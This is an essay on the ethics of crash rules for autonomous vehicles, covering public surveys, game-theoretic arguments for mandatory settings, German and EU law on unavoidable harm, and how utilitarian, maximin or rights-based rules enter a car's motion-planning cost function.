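*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys with 1,928 American participants in total. In a survey of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In a survey of 451 people, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

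The answers changed when the researchers asked about buying. They told 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, such as a family member, and to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. They gave a median of 50 points for morality to the algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten people. They also gave it 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but only 33 as a choice for their own.

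Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone benefits if other people's cars minimise deaths, but each person is safer in a car that prioritises its passengers. A law could require every car to minimise deaths, but participants disliked that too. Among 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

These answers to hypothetical questions came from people who were paid 25 cents each and did not represent the American public. The researchers warn that opinion could shift. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that participants who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the utilitarian car, and that most cars carry only one person. But the drop from 50 points to 33 came from a scenario in which the car killed a single passenger.

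### Surveys since 2024

*Should it stay, or swerve?*, published by Habla, Kataria and colleagues in 2024, reports a representative survey of 1,317 Swedes. Participants considered a self-driving car with a rock falling in front of it. The car can hit the rock, killing everyone inside, or swerve and kill the people on a pedestrian crossing. Each group has one to five people. Participants sacrificed the passengers in 78 per cent of their choices. This fell to 61 per cent when the pedestrians were jaywalking and rose to 89 per cent when they were children.

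Only 20 per cent of participants always saved the larger group. The average participant would let the car kill one pedestrian only if that saved about four passengers, but beyond that point they valued each extra pedestrian and each extra passenger about equally. This is closer to a rights-based rule with an exception for large numbers than to the utilitarian rule. The results show only how people think cars should behave, since the survey did not ask participants to choose a car for themselves.

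Some newer results suggest that people are less selfish as passengers than the 2015 surveys imply. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed a representative sample of Germans about ordinary traffic and found them willing to take some risk to benefit other road users. In *Understanding passenger acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, participants preferred a car that protected them when the choice was between one passenger's life and one pedestrian's. In most other conditions, they had no preference among cars that protected them, protected others or chose at random.

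Nazari and Noruzoliaee (2025), in *Planning and Policy for Safer Roads with Autonomous Vehicles*, found that the effect of a rule may depend on the city. They surveyed 176 people in San Francisco and 159 in San Antonio, then used a statistical model to simulate how different policies would change attitudes. Giving pedestrians priority significantly reduced willingness to ride in San Francisco. Attitudes in San Antonio were steadier and improved slightly, particularly when passengers had priority. Because the samples are small, this difference between the cities is tentative.

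Few surveys include a Rawlsian option. Nazari and Noruzoliaee describe one by Sui, who asked 460 people in China in 2023 about utilitarian, Rawlsian, self-interested and mixed algorithms. Participants rejected pure self-interest and pure utilitarianism at similarly high rates, and the mixed algorithm was the most popular.

People may also accept a rule and then override it. In the experiments in *Willingness to take responsibility*, participants could take over from a self-driving car that had already chosen its path. They did so more often when the car was about to sacrifice the driver, and tended to leave it in control when it was about to sacrifice pedestrians. If drivers can take over, a utilitarian car might therefore follow its rule only when the result suits the driver.

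### Why free choice leads to a Prisoner's Dilemma

Gogoll and Müller consider what would happen if owners could choose their own car's crash rule, an arrangement they call a personal ethics setting. The alternative is a mandatory ethics setting, with the same rule for every car. For simplicity, they assume that each owner chooses between protecting the car's occupants whatever the harm to others and minimising total harm.

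Their worked example, which Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises, has three people in two cars. On average, one person dies if the cars minimise harm and 1.5 die if each car protects its own occupants. We can extend the example to show what each owner gains by being selfish. Suppose one car carries two people and the other carries one, and the occupants of one car must die. Each person is equally likely to be in any seat, and each car is equally likely to be the one whose software decides. An owner's risk of death is then:

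| Owner's setting | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else protects their own occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Protect occupants | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If everyone minimises harm, the person travelling alone always dies, so each person's risk is one in three. An owner who secretly switches to self-protection halves their risk, because they survive whenever they are alone and their car decides. Self-protection is also safer for the owner if everyone else chooses it, but then each person's risk rises to one in two. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it can lead even generous people to choose self-protection, since someone willing to minimise harm only if others do the same will switch once enough others have.

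Gogoll and Müller conclude that even self-interested people should want one mandatory setting. They doubt that manufacturers could agree on one on their own, because the industry is global and the agreement might go against what customers want.

### Whether the argument favours the utilitarian rule

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives people a reason to give up free choice, but it doesn't determine which common rule they should adopt. In the three-person example, leximin would also save the two people, because anyone the cars don't protect dies. The rules differ only when the risks are unequal.

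Suppose one passenger and three pedestrians face one of two equally common dilemmas. In one, the car can impose a 0.5 risk of death on the passenger or a 0.4 risk on each pedestrian. In the other, it can impose a 0.1 risk on the passenger or a 0.8 risk on each pedestrian. The utilitarian rule protects the pedestrians in both dilemmas. Maximin protects the passenger in the first and the pedestrians in the second. Assume the car always keeps its lane under the rights-based rule, and that the pedestrians are ahead half the time and a barrier is ahead the other half.

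| Rule for every car | Passenger's average risk | Each pedestrian's average risk | Average over all four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Rights-based (keep lane) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Maximin | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Utilitarian | 0.30 | 0 | 0.08 |

Someone equally likely to be any of the four people would do better under any of the three common rules than if every car protected its passenger. The case against free choice therefore supports all three rules. Gogoll and Müller use a further argument, based on equal chances, to arrive at harm minimisation. Anyone who rejects that argument can still accept the case for a mandatory rule.

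The further step counts against maximin if the chances are equal. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, give the example of a car that can impose either a 0.9 risk of death on one pedestrian or a 0.6 risk on each of three passers-by. Under maximin, the car endangers the three. A person equally likely to be any of the four then has a 45 per cent chance of dying, compared with 22.5 per cent under the utilitarian rule.

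But people are not equally likely to be the passenger. With the figures in the table, someone who is the passenger in more than 44 per cent of these dilemmas is safer under maximin than under the utilitarian rule. If every car protects its passenger, someone who is the passenger more than two-thirds of the time is safer than under the utilitarian rule, and someone who is the passenger more than 89 per cent of the time is also safer than under maximin. Different risks would move these cut-offs and could make maximin worse for passengers. In dilemmas between cars and pedestrians, a person who never walks gains nothing from any of the three rules, so self-interest alone can't persuade everyone.

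### The ethical knob

Contissa and colleagues would leave the choice to the passenger. They imagine a car with an "ethical knob" that has three positions: altruistic (others come first), impartial (everyone counts equally) and egoistic (passengers come first). A continuous version gives the passenger's life a weight x between 0 and 1, and another person's life a weight of 1 − x. If swerving gives the passenger a risk of death p, and staying on course gives the other person a risk q, the car swerves when:

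xp < (1 − x)q

For example, a passenger who sets x at 0.6 values their own life 1.5 times as much as a stranger's. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, the two sides are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If q is 0.7, the right side falls to 0.28 and the car stays on course, although an impartial car would still swerve. At a setting of 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10 per cent risk.

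The knob might make people more willing to use self-driving cars, since they could follow their own moral views and change the setting when a child was on board. But it also gives passengers the free choice that Gogoll and Müller warn about, and a self-interested passenger would set it to egoistic. To restrain such choices, Contissa and colleagues suggest a higher insurance premium for selfish settings and a legal limit on how selfish a setting can be.

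The premium would probably be too small to matter. Suppose there are 300 dilemmas a year in the United States and a selfish setting kills one extra person in each. At Leben's figure of $4.1 million per life, the cost is $1.23 billion, spread over about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. Someone who travels 10,000 miles a year would pay less than $4 extra. A legal limit would work better, but self-interested passengers would all set the knob at the limit, so in practice it would become a mandatory setting.

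*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory. But as Leben points out, collision-avoidance software still ranks possible collisions. The manufacturer would therefore choose the ranking instead of owners or governments, and its interests are closer to those of its customers than to those of pedestrians.

### Pedestrians who take advantage of cautious cars

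Pedestrians can also change their behaviour. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the game of chicken to crossings. In this game, two players want the same space, each would like the other to give way, and the worst result is that neither does. A pedestrian usually hesitates in front of a human driver, who might not stop. A self-driving car avoids risk by design, so a pedestrian who knows this can step out and make it wait.

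Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 unit from crossing first and loses 1,000 in a collision. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 100 human drivers would fail to stop, the pedestrian should wait for a human driver but can step out in front of a self-driving car that always stops.

This only works if pedestrians can tell self-driving cars from other cars. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports that Millard-Ball's paper makes this assumption. If pedestrians couldn't tell them apart, the same figures would make stepping out worthwhile only once about 90 per cent of cars were self-driving.

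If pedestrians did learn to do this, self-driving cars would be slow in busy streets. In the 2016 article *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball imagines Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050. Slow journeys could discourage people from switching to safer cars, although UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university, notes that the same change could make neighbourhoods better for walking. Manufacturers have little reason to program cars to stop less readily. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, reports that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for their cars' collisions, which gives them a strong incentive to make the cars stop every time.

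Millard-Ball's game models ordinary yielding, when the car still has room to stop. A crash rule matters only when someone steps out too late for the car to stop. In the base case, a utilitarian car swerves, which removes most of the danger of stepping out carelessly by endangering the passenger instead. But few people would deliberately accept even the remaining 1 per cent risk of death to save a few seconds, so the crash rule probably affects pedestrians' behaviour much less than the car's everyday caution does.

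### Whether people are less selfish when they program a car

The Prisoner's Dilemma assumes that owners will choose selfishly. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch tested how people behave when a car acts for them. In computerised experiments, 1,225 volunteers faced a social dilemma involving self-driving vehicles (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making*, 2019). Those who programmed their vehicles in advance cooperated more than those who drove themselves.

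The researchers think programming a machine makes people less selfish because short-term selfish rewards are less prominent in their minds. This surprised Jonathan Gratch, who says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had expected people to become more selfish when a machine represented them. Personal experience also influenced how participants programmed their vehicles.

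These experiments give some hope that not all owners would choose the egoistic setting. However, nobody's life was at stake in them, and a question about a fatal crash may have the opposite effect by making people think about their own death. Participants in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues were also deciding in advance, and they still preferred cars that would protect them.

Other road users may not reciprocate when a self-driving car cooperates. de Melo and Terada (*Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, 2019) found that people cooperate less with machines than with humans, though the difference disappeared when a machine displayed cooperative emotions. If the same is true on the road, human drivers and pedestrians could take advantage of considerate owners' cars.

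### What manufacturers gain by favouring occupants

A manufacturer that promises to protect its customers first could win sales from one that doesn't. *All things equal*, a 2025 interview study with experts on self-driving vehicles, presumes commercial motives behind Mercedes's statements and a Google patent for positioning a car within its lane to reduce its own risk. It also reports an argument that favouring occupants could save lives overall, because more people would buy the cars.

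In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey argues that manufacturers should not systematically favour occupants. In one example, a self-driving car with one occupant meets a bus carrying 31 people on a cliffside road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus has about a 90 per cent chance of going over the cliff. If the car steers into the cliff wall, its occupant has about a 10 per cent chance of dying. A car that always protected its occupant would therefore cause about 28 expected deaths to avoid an expected 0.1.

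Berkey also objects that cars that favour their occupants would be unfair, because wealthier people will probably buy self-driving cars first and danger would shift onto people who can't afford one. Large SUVs already do this to some extent. Berkey accepts that self-driving cars that favour their occupants would be better than none if they made everyone safer, but doubts that these are the only options, since buyers might accept a fairer rule once they understood how safe the cars were. The numbers support this, since self-driving cars that halved American road deaths and sacrificed 300 passengers a year would prevent about 65 deaths for every passenger sacrificed.

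Berkey thinks no company should be the first to sell cars that favour their occupants, but once one company does, the others are probably permitted to follow. This is ethically reasonable, since a company that holds back alone might lose customers and achieve nothing else, but it is a weak safeguard because a single company could release all the others from the obligation.

### Who gains by deviating from each rule

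Under the utilitarian rule, people who travel alone gain most from installing self-protecting software or seizing the wheel. A mandatory setting would need software inspections and some limit on taking over during an emergency. Owners could also protect themselves without breaking the rule by carrying more people. In the base case, swerving lowers each occupant's survival probability by 0.98 and raises the sum of the four pedestrians' survival probabilities by 3.76, so with four occupants the car would brake. Gogoll and Müller mention that owners might pay people to ride with them, but think it unlikely. Owners could more cheaply put a dummy in the back seat, so the car would need a reliable way to count its occupants.

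Under maximin, occupants get more protection if they appear more fragile, but not if there are more of them. Making a car less safe would be self-defeating, as leaving a helmet at home would be, but a manufacturer could exaggerate the occupants' risk in the software. Suppose braking gives each of four pedestrians a 0.08 risk of death, while swerving gives the passenger a 0.05 risk and leaves the pedestrians unharmed. Both rules make the car swerve. To keep it in its lane, the manufacturer could report the passenger's risk as 0.09 under maximin, but would have to report more than 0.32 under the utilitarian rule. Independent testing could expose the larger exaggeration fairly easily. The smaller one is within the normal error of many injury estimates, so regulators might have to supply the risk formula themselves.

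A rights-based rule that keeps the car in its lane gives pedestrians little reason to step out late, because the car will brake but never swerve to save them. The passenger gains if the car breaks this rule when the danger is in its own lane, such as when a truck is coming head-on and the only escape is across the pavement. Investigators could detect the violation from the car's recorded path without estimating anyone's chance of survival. But if manufacturers could define the default manoeuvre, they could choose one that favoured their customers and still comply, so a regulator would have to define it for all of them.

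## What the law allows a crash rule to consider

German and European Union laws limit how designers may program a driverless car to act when it can't avoid endangering someone. They restrict which facts about people the software may use and whose safety it may sacrifice, but they don't name the utilitarian, maximin or rights-based rule. Much of this law began with a German ethics commission.

### The German Ethics Commission's guidelines

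In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. Its fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The Ethics Commission (2017) issued twenty rules, which are guidelines and not law.

The rules give priority to preventing dilemmas. If one arises anyway, the car must accept damage to property or animals when this prevents injury to people. The Commission knew this could go wrong, for example if the car hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill. It adopted the rule because current technology could follow it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

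The ninth rule deals with choices between people:

- The software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

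The second and third points seem to conflict. The ban on offsetting follows a 2006 judgment of the Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act, which would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. The Commission thought programming a car was different, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. If the program reduces every road user's risk equally, then beforehand it is in the interest of everyone, including the people it later harms. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk beforehand although it harms a few people.

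However, the Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It left open what the car should do if several people are already in immediate danger. Saving as many as possible seemed reasonable to it, but its members could not agree and recommended further study. The two points are compatible if the car may minimise deaths among people already in danger but may not endanger someone who was safe. This is close to Hübner and White's mixed rule.

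The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally is hard to meet. In the earlier example with one passenger and three pedestrians, the utilitarian rule greatly lowers the average risk of death compared with a rule that protects the passenger. But it raises the risk from 6 to 27 per cent for someone who is the passenger nine times out of ten. The vaccination argument works best for people who walk roughly as often as they ride.

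The Commission also doubted that software could settle a choice between one life and another. In German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but is not necessarily culpable. A court makes that judgement afterwards, knowing all the circumstances, and the Commission thought programmers could not easily turn it into a general instruction written beforehand. This objection applies to all three rules, though leaving dilemmas out of the program doesn't avoid the choice.

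### Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act

In 2021 Germany turned part of the guidelines into law. The bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. It covers vehicles that drive themselves without a driver in an approved area. Each must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

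- The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, such as property or health, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not give any further weight to personal characteristics.

The government's explanation of the bill gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. The government reasoned that no list of individual dilemmas could be complete, so it preferred a general framework within which programmers would set the details.

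Section 1e leaves out the Commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another and its protection of uninvolved people. Both may still matter in court, because the German government wrote that any provision on dilemmas must respect the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and life, and that the weighing of interests should take account of the Commission's points. The section does cover uninvolved people when a human supervisor instructs the car remotely. The car must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, whether or not they are taking part in traffic.

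The three conditions were still in force in May 2026, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service. Many German cities were testing driverless public transport by then, and some manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis in 2026, but nobody had introduced either in significant numbers.

### The EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles

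A manufacturer can also seek approval for the whole EU under Regulation 2022/1426. The regulation requires the car to detect the risk of a collision, and to brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise the risks to its occupants and other road users. When the car cannot avoid putting one person's life or another's at risk, it must not weight people by personal characteristics or put the protection of its occupants above that of people outside. Under the regulation, the car's strategy "should" also take the vulnerability of road users into account.

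These provisions remained in force in 2026. Manufacturers could register only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU. In March, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit for cars that park themselves, but left the provisions on dilemmas unchanged. Its requirements are, in effect, meant to rule out dilemmas in car parks. A self-parking car may travel at no more than 30 kilometres an hour and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, even if they suddenly cross in front of it.

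The table compares the provisions on unavoidable harm. "No specific rule" means the provision doesn't address the question, although constitutional or criminal law still might.

| Question | Ethics Commission, 2017 | Section 1e, 2021 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the car weigh personal characteristics? | No | No | No |
| May it favour the larger group? | Possibly, through general programming, but it may not offset lives | No specific rule | No specific rule |
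| May it sacrifice uninvolved people? | No | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| May it put its passengers first? | They need not sacrifice themselves, but may not sacrifice uninvolved people | No specific rule | No |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety overall. A crash rule that noticeably increased deaths could count against a vehicle under these principles, even if the rule was fairer to the person worst off.

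### Whether the car may count people

The size of a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it, so the utilitarian rule appears to comply with the wording of both section 1e and the EU regulation. The requirements to reduce harm and minimise risk seem to favour it. The Commission's guidelines are stricter. In the base case, the passenger is safe if the car brakes, so swerving into the wall sacrifices one person to save four. The guidelines reject such a sacrifice and any duty on a car's user to die for others. A utilitarian car would therefore be easier to justify under the guidelines if everyone was already in serious danger.

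Maximin, by contrast, doesn't offset victims against each other by number, but it can be hard to reconcile with a duty to reduce harm. In the earlier example of ten pedestrians and a cyclist, the maximin car stays in its lane although this causes far more expected deaths. Its manufacturer could argue that the car minimises the greatest risk to any one person. A regulator might accept this as minimising risk, though it is hardly the most natural meaning of the phrase.

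Maximin can also sacrifice people. If the 0.05 and the 0.01 in the base case are swapped, it steers the car and its passenger into the wall. The Commission's objection to sacrificing a safe person still applies, even though the software never counted people.

A rights-based rule with braking in lane as its default fits the guidelines better, because it doesn't endanger a safe person to rescue someone else. But a car that literally did nothing would breach both laws. The EU regulation requires the car to brake and, where appropriate, steer around a hazard. A designer would have to apply the filter described earlier and then have the car choose the least harmful manoeuvre that passes it.

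The utilitarian and maximin rules can both conflict with the Commission's guidelines when someone is on the pavement. Suppose a car must hit either a pedestrian in the road, who would have a 0.50 chance of survival, or a bystander on the pavement, who would have a 0.60 chance. Under both rules, the car would hit the bystander, whom the guidelines protect. A designer could avoid this conflict by excluding every path onto the pavement before applying either rule. It is less clear whether the guidelines protect the four pedestrians in the base case. The guidelines protect people who are not involved in generating "mobility risks", but don't specify whether someone crossing a road on foot is involved.

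### Age and body size in survival estimates

All three texts clearly rule out weighting people by their remaining years of healthy life, because that depends on age and health. It is less clear whether they rule out using age only to estimate someone's chance of surviving. A manufacturer could argue that the law allows this because it gives every life the same value and uses the fact that old people are more fragile only to predict injuries more accurately.

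This argument is weaker when we consider its effect on the people involved. Suppose a car must hit either a 20-year-old or an 80-year-old at 50 kilometres an hour. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, their risks of death are about 4 and 22 per cent. Under both the utilitarian and maximin rules, the car would hit the 20-year-old only because of age. The Commission prohibits "any distinction" based on personal features, which seems to cover this. Section 1e and the EU regulation prohibit "weighting", which leaves the manufacturer more room to argue, but age would still determine who was hit.

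Body size is probably treated like age, since the German texts list physical constitution alongside it. The EU regulation uses "vulnerable road users" for groups such as pedestrians and cyclists, so its sentence on vulnerability may not allow a car to consider body size. The two provisions are compatible if the car may consider that a pedestrian isn't protected by a vehicle, but not that a particular pedestrian is frail.

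The safest design would therefore use impact speed and angle, the type of road user and the shape of the vehicle, and assume average values for age, sex and size. Waymo's earlier injury curves, which average over the ages of American pedestrians, would suit this approach better than its newer, more detailed ones. But the car's estimates of risk would be less accurate. In the example of the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old, the car would treat the two as tied and choose at random, so the average risk of death would be 13 per cent instead of 4 per cent.

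It is less clear whether a crash rule may consider helmets. A helmet is equipment, not part of a person's physical constitution, but the German list of characteristics gives only examples and could include helmets. A cautious designer would ignore them too.

These limits apply only once danger to somebody is unavoidable. A car may still slow down near a school because children run into the road. Whether the limits apply therefore depends on the threshold at which a dilemma begins, which Leben left open in his definition of the danger cone.

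### Whether passengers may come first

The EU regulation rules out a car that always protects its occupants, because such a car would subordinate the people outside. For the same reason, it rules out an "ethical knob" that gives the passenger's life a weight above 0.5. It doesn't stop a manufacturer from giving extra weight to people outside, although the car must still minimise the risks to its occupants.

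The rule sometimes allows a car to save its passenger at a pedestrian's expense. In the base case, the maximin car brakes because the passenger has the lowest chance of surviving a crash, not because the passenger is inside. Von Hugo's remark about saving "the one in the car" could be consistent with the rule if he meant saving whoever the car was surest of saving, but not if he meant giving customers priority.

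The German texts are more favourable to passengers. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving argued that society can't require someone to die for others merely because they are using a car, so protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting others. This counts against a utilitarian rule that would make a car drive its passenger into a wall to save others. But the commission's guidelines also forbid sacrificing uninvolved people, so a car could not save its passenger by driving into a café.

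### How an authority would check the rule

A rule against weighting people is useful only if someone can detect a breach. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), official guidance on applying the regulation, covers testing and the conditions in which a vehicle may operate, but gives no guidance on the section about emergencies. However, the approval procedure it describes requires the manufacturer to analyse how the system chooses emergency manoeuvres, and the authority examines that analysis through spot checks and tests.

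The manufacturer must also show that the system would not increase the risk to occupants and other road users compared with human driving, both overall and in each scenario relevant to safety. A rule that swerves could fail this test. Suppose that in the base case human drivers would brake, while a utilitarian car would swerve, which reduces expected deaths but makes the passenger's death almost certain. The car passes if the authority adds the risks together, but fails if occupants and other road users must each be no worse off.

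After a crash, an investigator would have little evidence of the rule the car applied. The EU regulation requires the system to record when an emergency manoeuvre started, whether there was a collision, and the time and position. The German bill added details such as speed and acceleration, and also required storage after near-accidents. Neither list includes the paths the software rejected or the survival chances it calculated. An investigator could see that the car hit the 20-year-old, but not whether age was the reason. Requiring cars to store the payoff table would provide the missing evidence.

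### The Moral Machine experiment

Public opinion differs sharply from these laws on whether age should matter. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories, using an online game in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must either stay on course or swerve. In each session, players saw 13 pairs of outcomes and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The characters were passengers or pedestrians, and some were pets. They varied in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and some pedestrians crossed legally while others did not.

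Because the game combined these features at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. This preference was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than elsewhere.

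The first preference agrees with German and EU law, and the second is at least compatible with the wording of both. The law forbids the third, which also conflicts with a rule based on accurate survival estimates. If a car must hit either the 20-year-old or the 80-year-old, the law gives neither of them priority. Most players would probably spare the 20-year-old, but a utilitarian or maximin car using their ages to estimate survival would spare the 80-year-old, who is less likely to survive being hit.

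Critics object that the experiment measured prejudice. Players also tended to spare fit people over overweight people, executives over homeless people, and dogs over criminals. Few people would want a car to act on such preferences, and no car could reliably identify a criminal or an executive. If these answers reflect bias, the answers about age might too.

The format may also have produced some of the preferences. Every question required a choice between two groups, so players who thought age should not matter could not say so. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested this in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) by adding an option to treat both sides equally. Most participants chose it, a result much closer to the German rule. The players were also unrepresentative, since they had found the game themselves and were disproportionately young, educated men.

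The preference for children also appeared in the Swedish survey by Habla and colleagues, so it is probably not just a product of the game. But a common preference doesn't show that a law against acting on it is wrong, because bans on discrimination exist partly to protect people from the majority's preferences.

Awad and colleagues warned that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain this to the public, and should expect a backlash when a self-driving car kills a child. They did not argue that governments should simply adopt the players' answers. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the German commission, took up the task of explanation in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, where he discusses when technology should not differentiate between children and adults. The principle in the article's headline is "Programmers should not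 decide who lives and who dies".

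## Building a rule into the car's motion planner

A crash rule affects the car only through its motion planner, the software that generates possible paths, scores them and picks one many times a second. Leben illustrates this with a self-driving wheelchair that Benjamin Kuipers and Jong Jin Park developed for busy hallways at the University of Michigan. The software maps the wheelchair's surroundings, predicts where people will walk and generates about 400 possible paths. It identifies those likely to end in a collision, compares the rest with the quickest route to the goal, and steers the wheelchair along the best one. It repeats this up to five times a second, so it usually replaces a path long before completing it.

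Many motion planners score each possible path for risk, delay and discomfort, add up the scores and choose the path with the lowest total. The risk score is the sum of everyone's risk under the utilitarian rule and the highest individual risk under maximin. A rights-based rule removes the paths it forbids before the planner scores the rest.

### Why the rule applies to every path

A designer could instead put the rule in a separate emergency program that takes over when a dilemma begins. But the software would have to detect that moment, and Leben's definition of a dilemma doesn't specify the threshold. Risk estimates also fluctuate, so a car near the threshold might switch between the normal planner and the emergency program several times a second. The car might already have lost its best options by the time the emergency program took over, because its earlier speed and position determine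 which paths remain.

The ranking also matters when there is no emergency. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving towards the cyclist increases the cyclist's risk, while moving towards the truck increases the risk to the car's occupants. A planner that counted only the occupants' risk would always keep closer to the cyclist.

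If the planner counts risk as a cost on every path, one formula covers both ordinary driving and emergencies. In ordinary driving the risks are tiny, so delay and comfort determine most decisions. As the danger grows, the cost of risk outweighs them without any change to the program.

### Leben's potential field

Leben suggests building the rule into a potential field, which assigns a value to every point around the car. He compares the field to a rubber sheet, pulled down at the destination and up around obstacles, so that a marble on it rolls towards the destination and around the obstacles. A car can steer the same way by always moving in the direction of steepest descent. Leben would set the height around each obstacle according to the risk of death for the worst-off person in that collision, so the car keeps furthest from the collisions that are worst under maximin.

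He concedes that a strong enough goal can outweigh this repulsion. Suppose the goal lowers the surface by 30 units along the quickest route, and a 20 per cent risk of death to a pedestrian raises it by 20, for a net value of −10. A slower route that endangers no one has a value of only −5, so the car takes the quicker route and endangers the pedestrian to save time.

Leben accepts this as a consequence of his moral theory, which allows that acting immorally is occasionally in a person's interest. Even if that is true of people, it is a poor reason to build the same weakness into a car. A designer could make the repulsion much stronger. But if no goal could ever outweigh a risk, the car would never set off, because every journey carries some risk. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem.

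The field also can't fully represent Leben's rule, because a single height at each point can't store the whole list of risks that leximin needs to break ties. If the software adds overlapping fields together, a gap between two pedestrians who each face a 0.2 risk gets a height of 0.4, which is the utilitarian total. To follow maximin, the software would have to use the higher of the two values rather than add them.

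### How the Munich planner estimates risk

Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built a planner that combines several ethical principles in one cost function, and published its code. Geisslinger developed it further in the 2024 work, a doctoral dissertation that Leben helped to examine. The planner has four steps:

1. Generate paths for the next two seconds by varying the car's position across the road and its final speed.
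2. Sort the paths into four groups: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. Keep only the best group that contains any paths.
3. Calculate the cost of each remaining path.
4. Follow the path with the lowest cost, and start again after a tenth of a second.

The risk to each person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts each road user's future position as a bell-shaped distribution of possible positions. The probability of a collision is the share of that distribution that overlaps the car's planned position.

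Harm depends on how abruptly each party's speed changes. If A and B have masses m and speeds v, and α is the angle between their directions, the change in A's speed is:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

When a 1,500-kilogram car hits a standing 80-kilogram pedestrian at 50 kilometres an hour, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 47 kilometres an hour and the car's by about 3. An injury risk function converts the change in speed into a harm score, H, which is the probability of a serious injury. Leben's harm value is based on death instead. The function has separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles, which are fitted to American crash records and don't use age or sex.

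For each path, the planner uses the highest risk each person faces at any moment during the two seconds. It doesn't add up the risks at successive moments, because they mostly come from the same possible collision.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* objects that the Munich planner treats risk as if it were the same for both parties to a collision. The objection is mistaken about severity, since the harm model gives the pedestrian and the car's occupants very different scores. It is right about uncertainty, because the planner accounts for how well the car can predict other road users but not how well they can predict the car.

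### The terms in the cost function

The risk cost of a path combines four terms. R₁ to Rₙ are the risks to the n people involved:

- **Total risk (B)** is the average of everyone's risk. It corresponds to the utilitarian rule.
- **Equality (E)** is the average difference in risk between each pair of people.
- **Worst-off (M)** is the greatest harm anyone could suffer on the path, raised to a power γ that brings it closer in size to the other terms.
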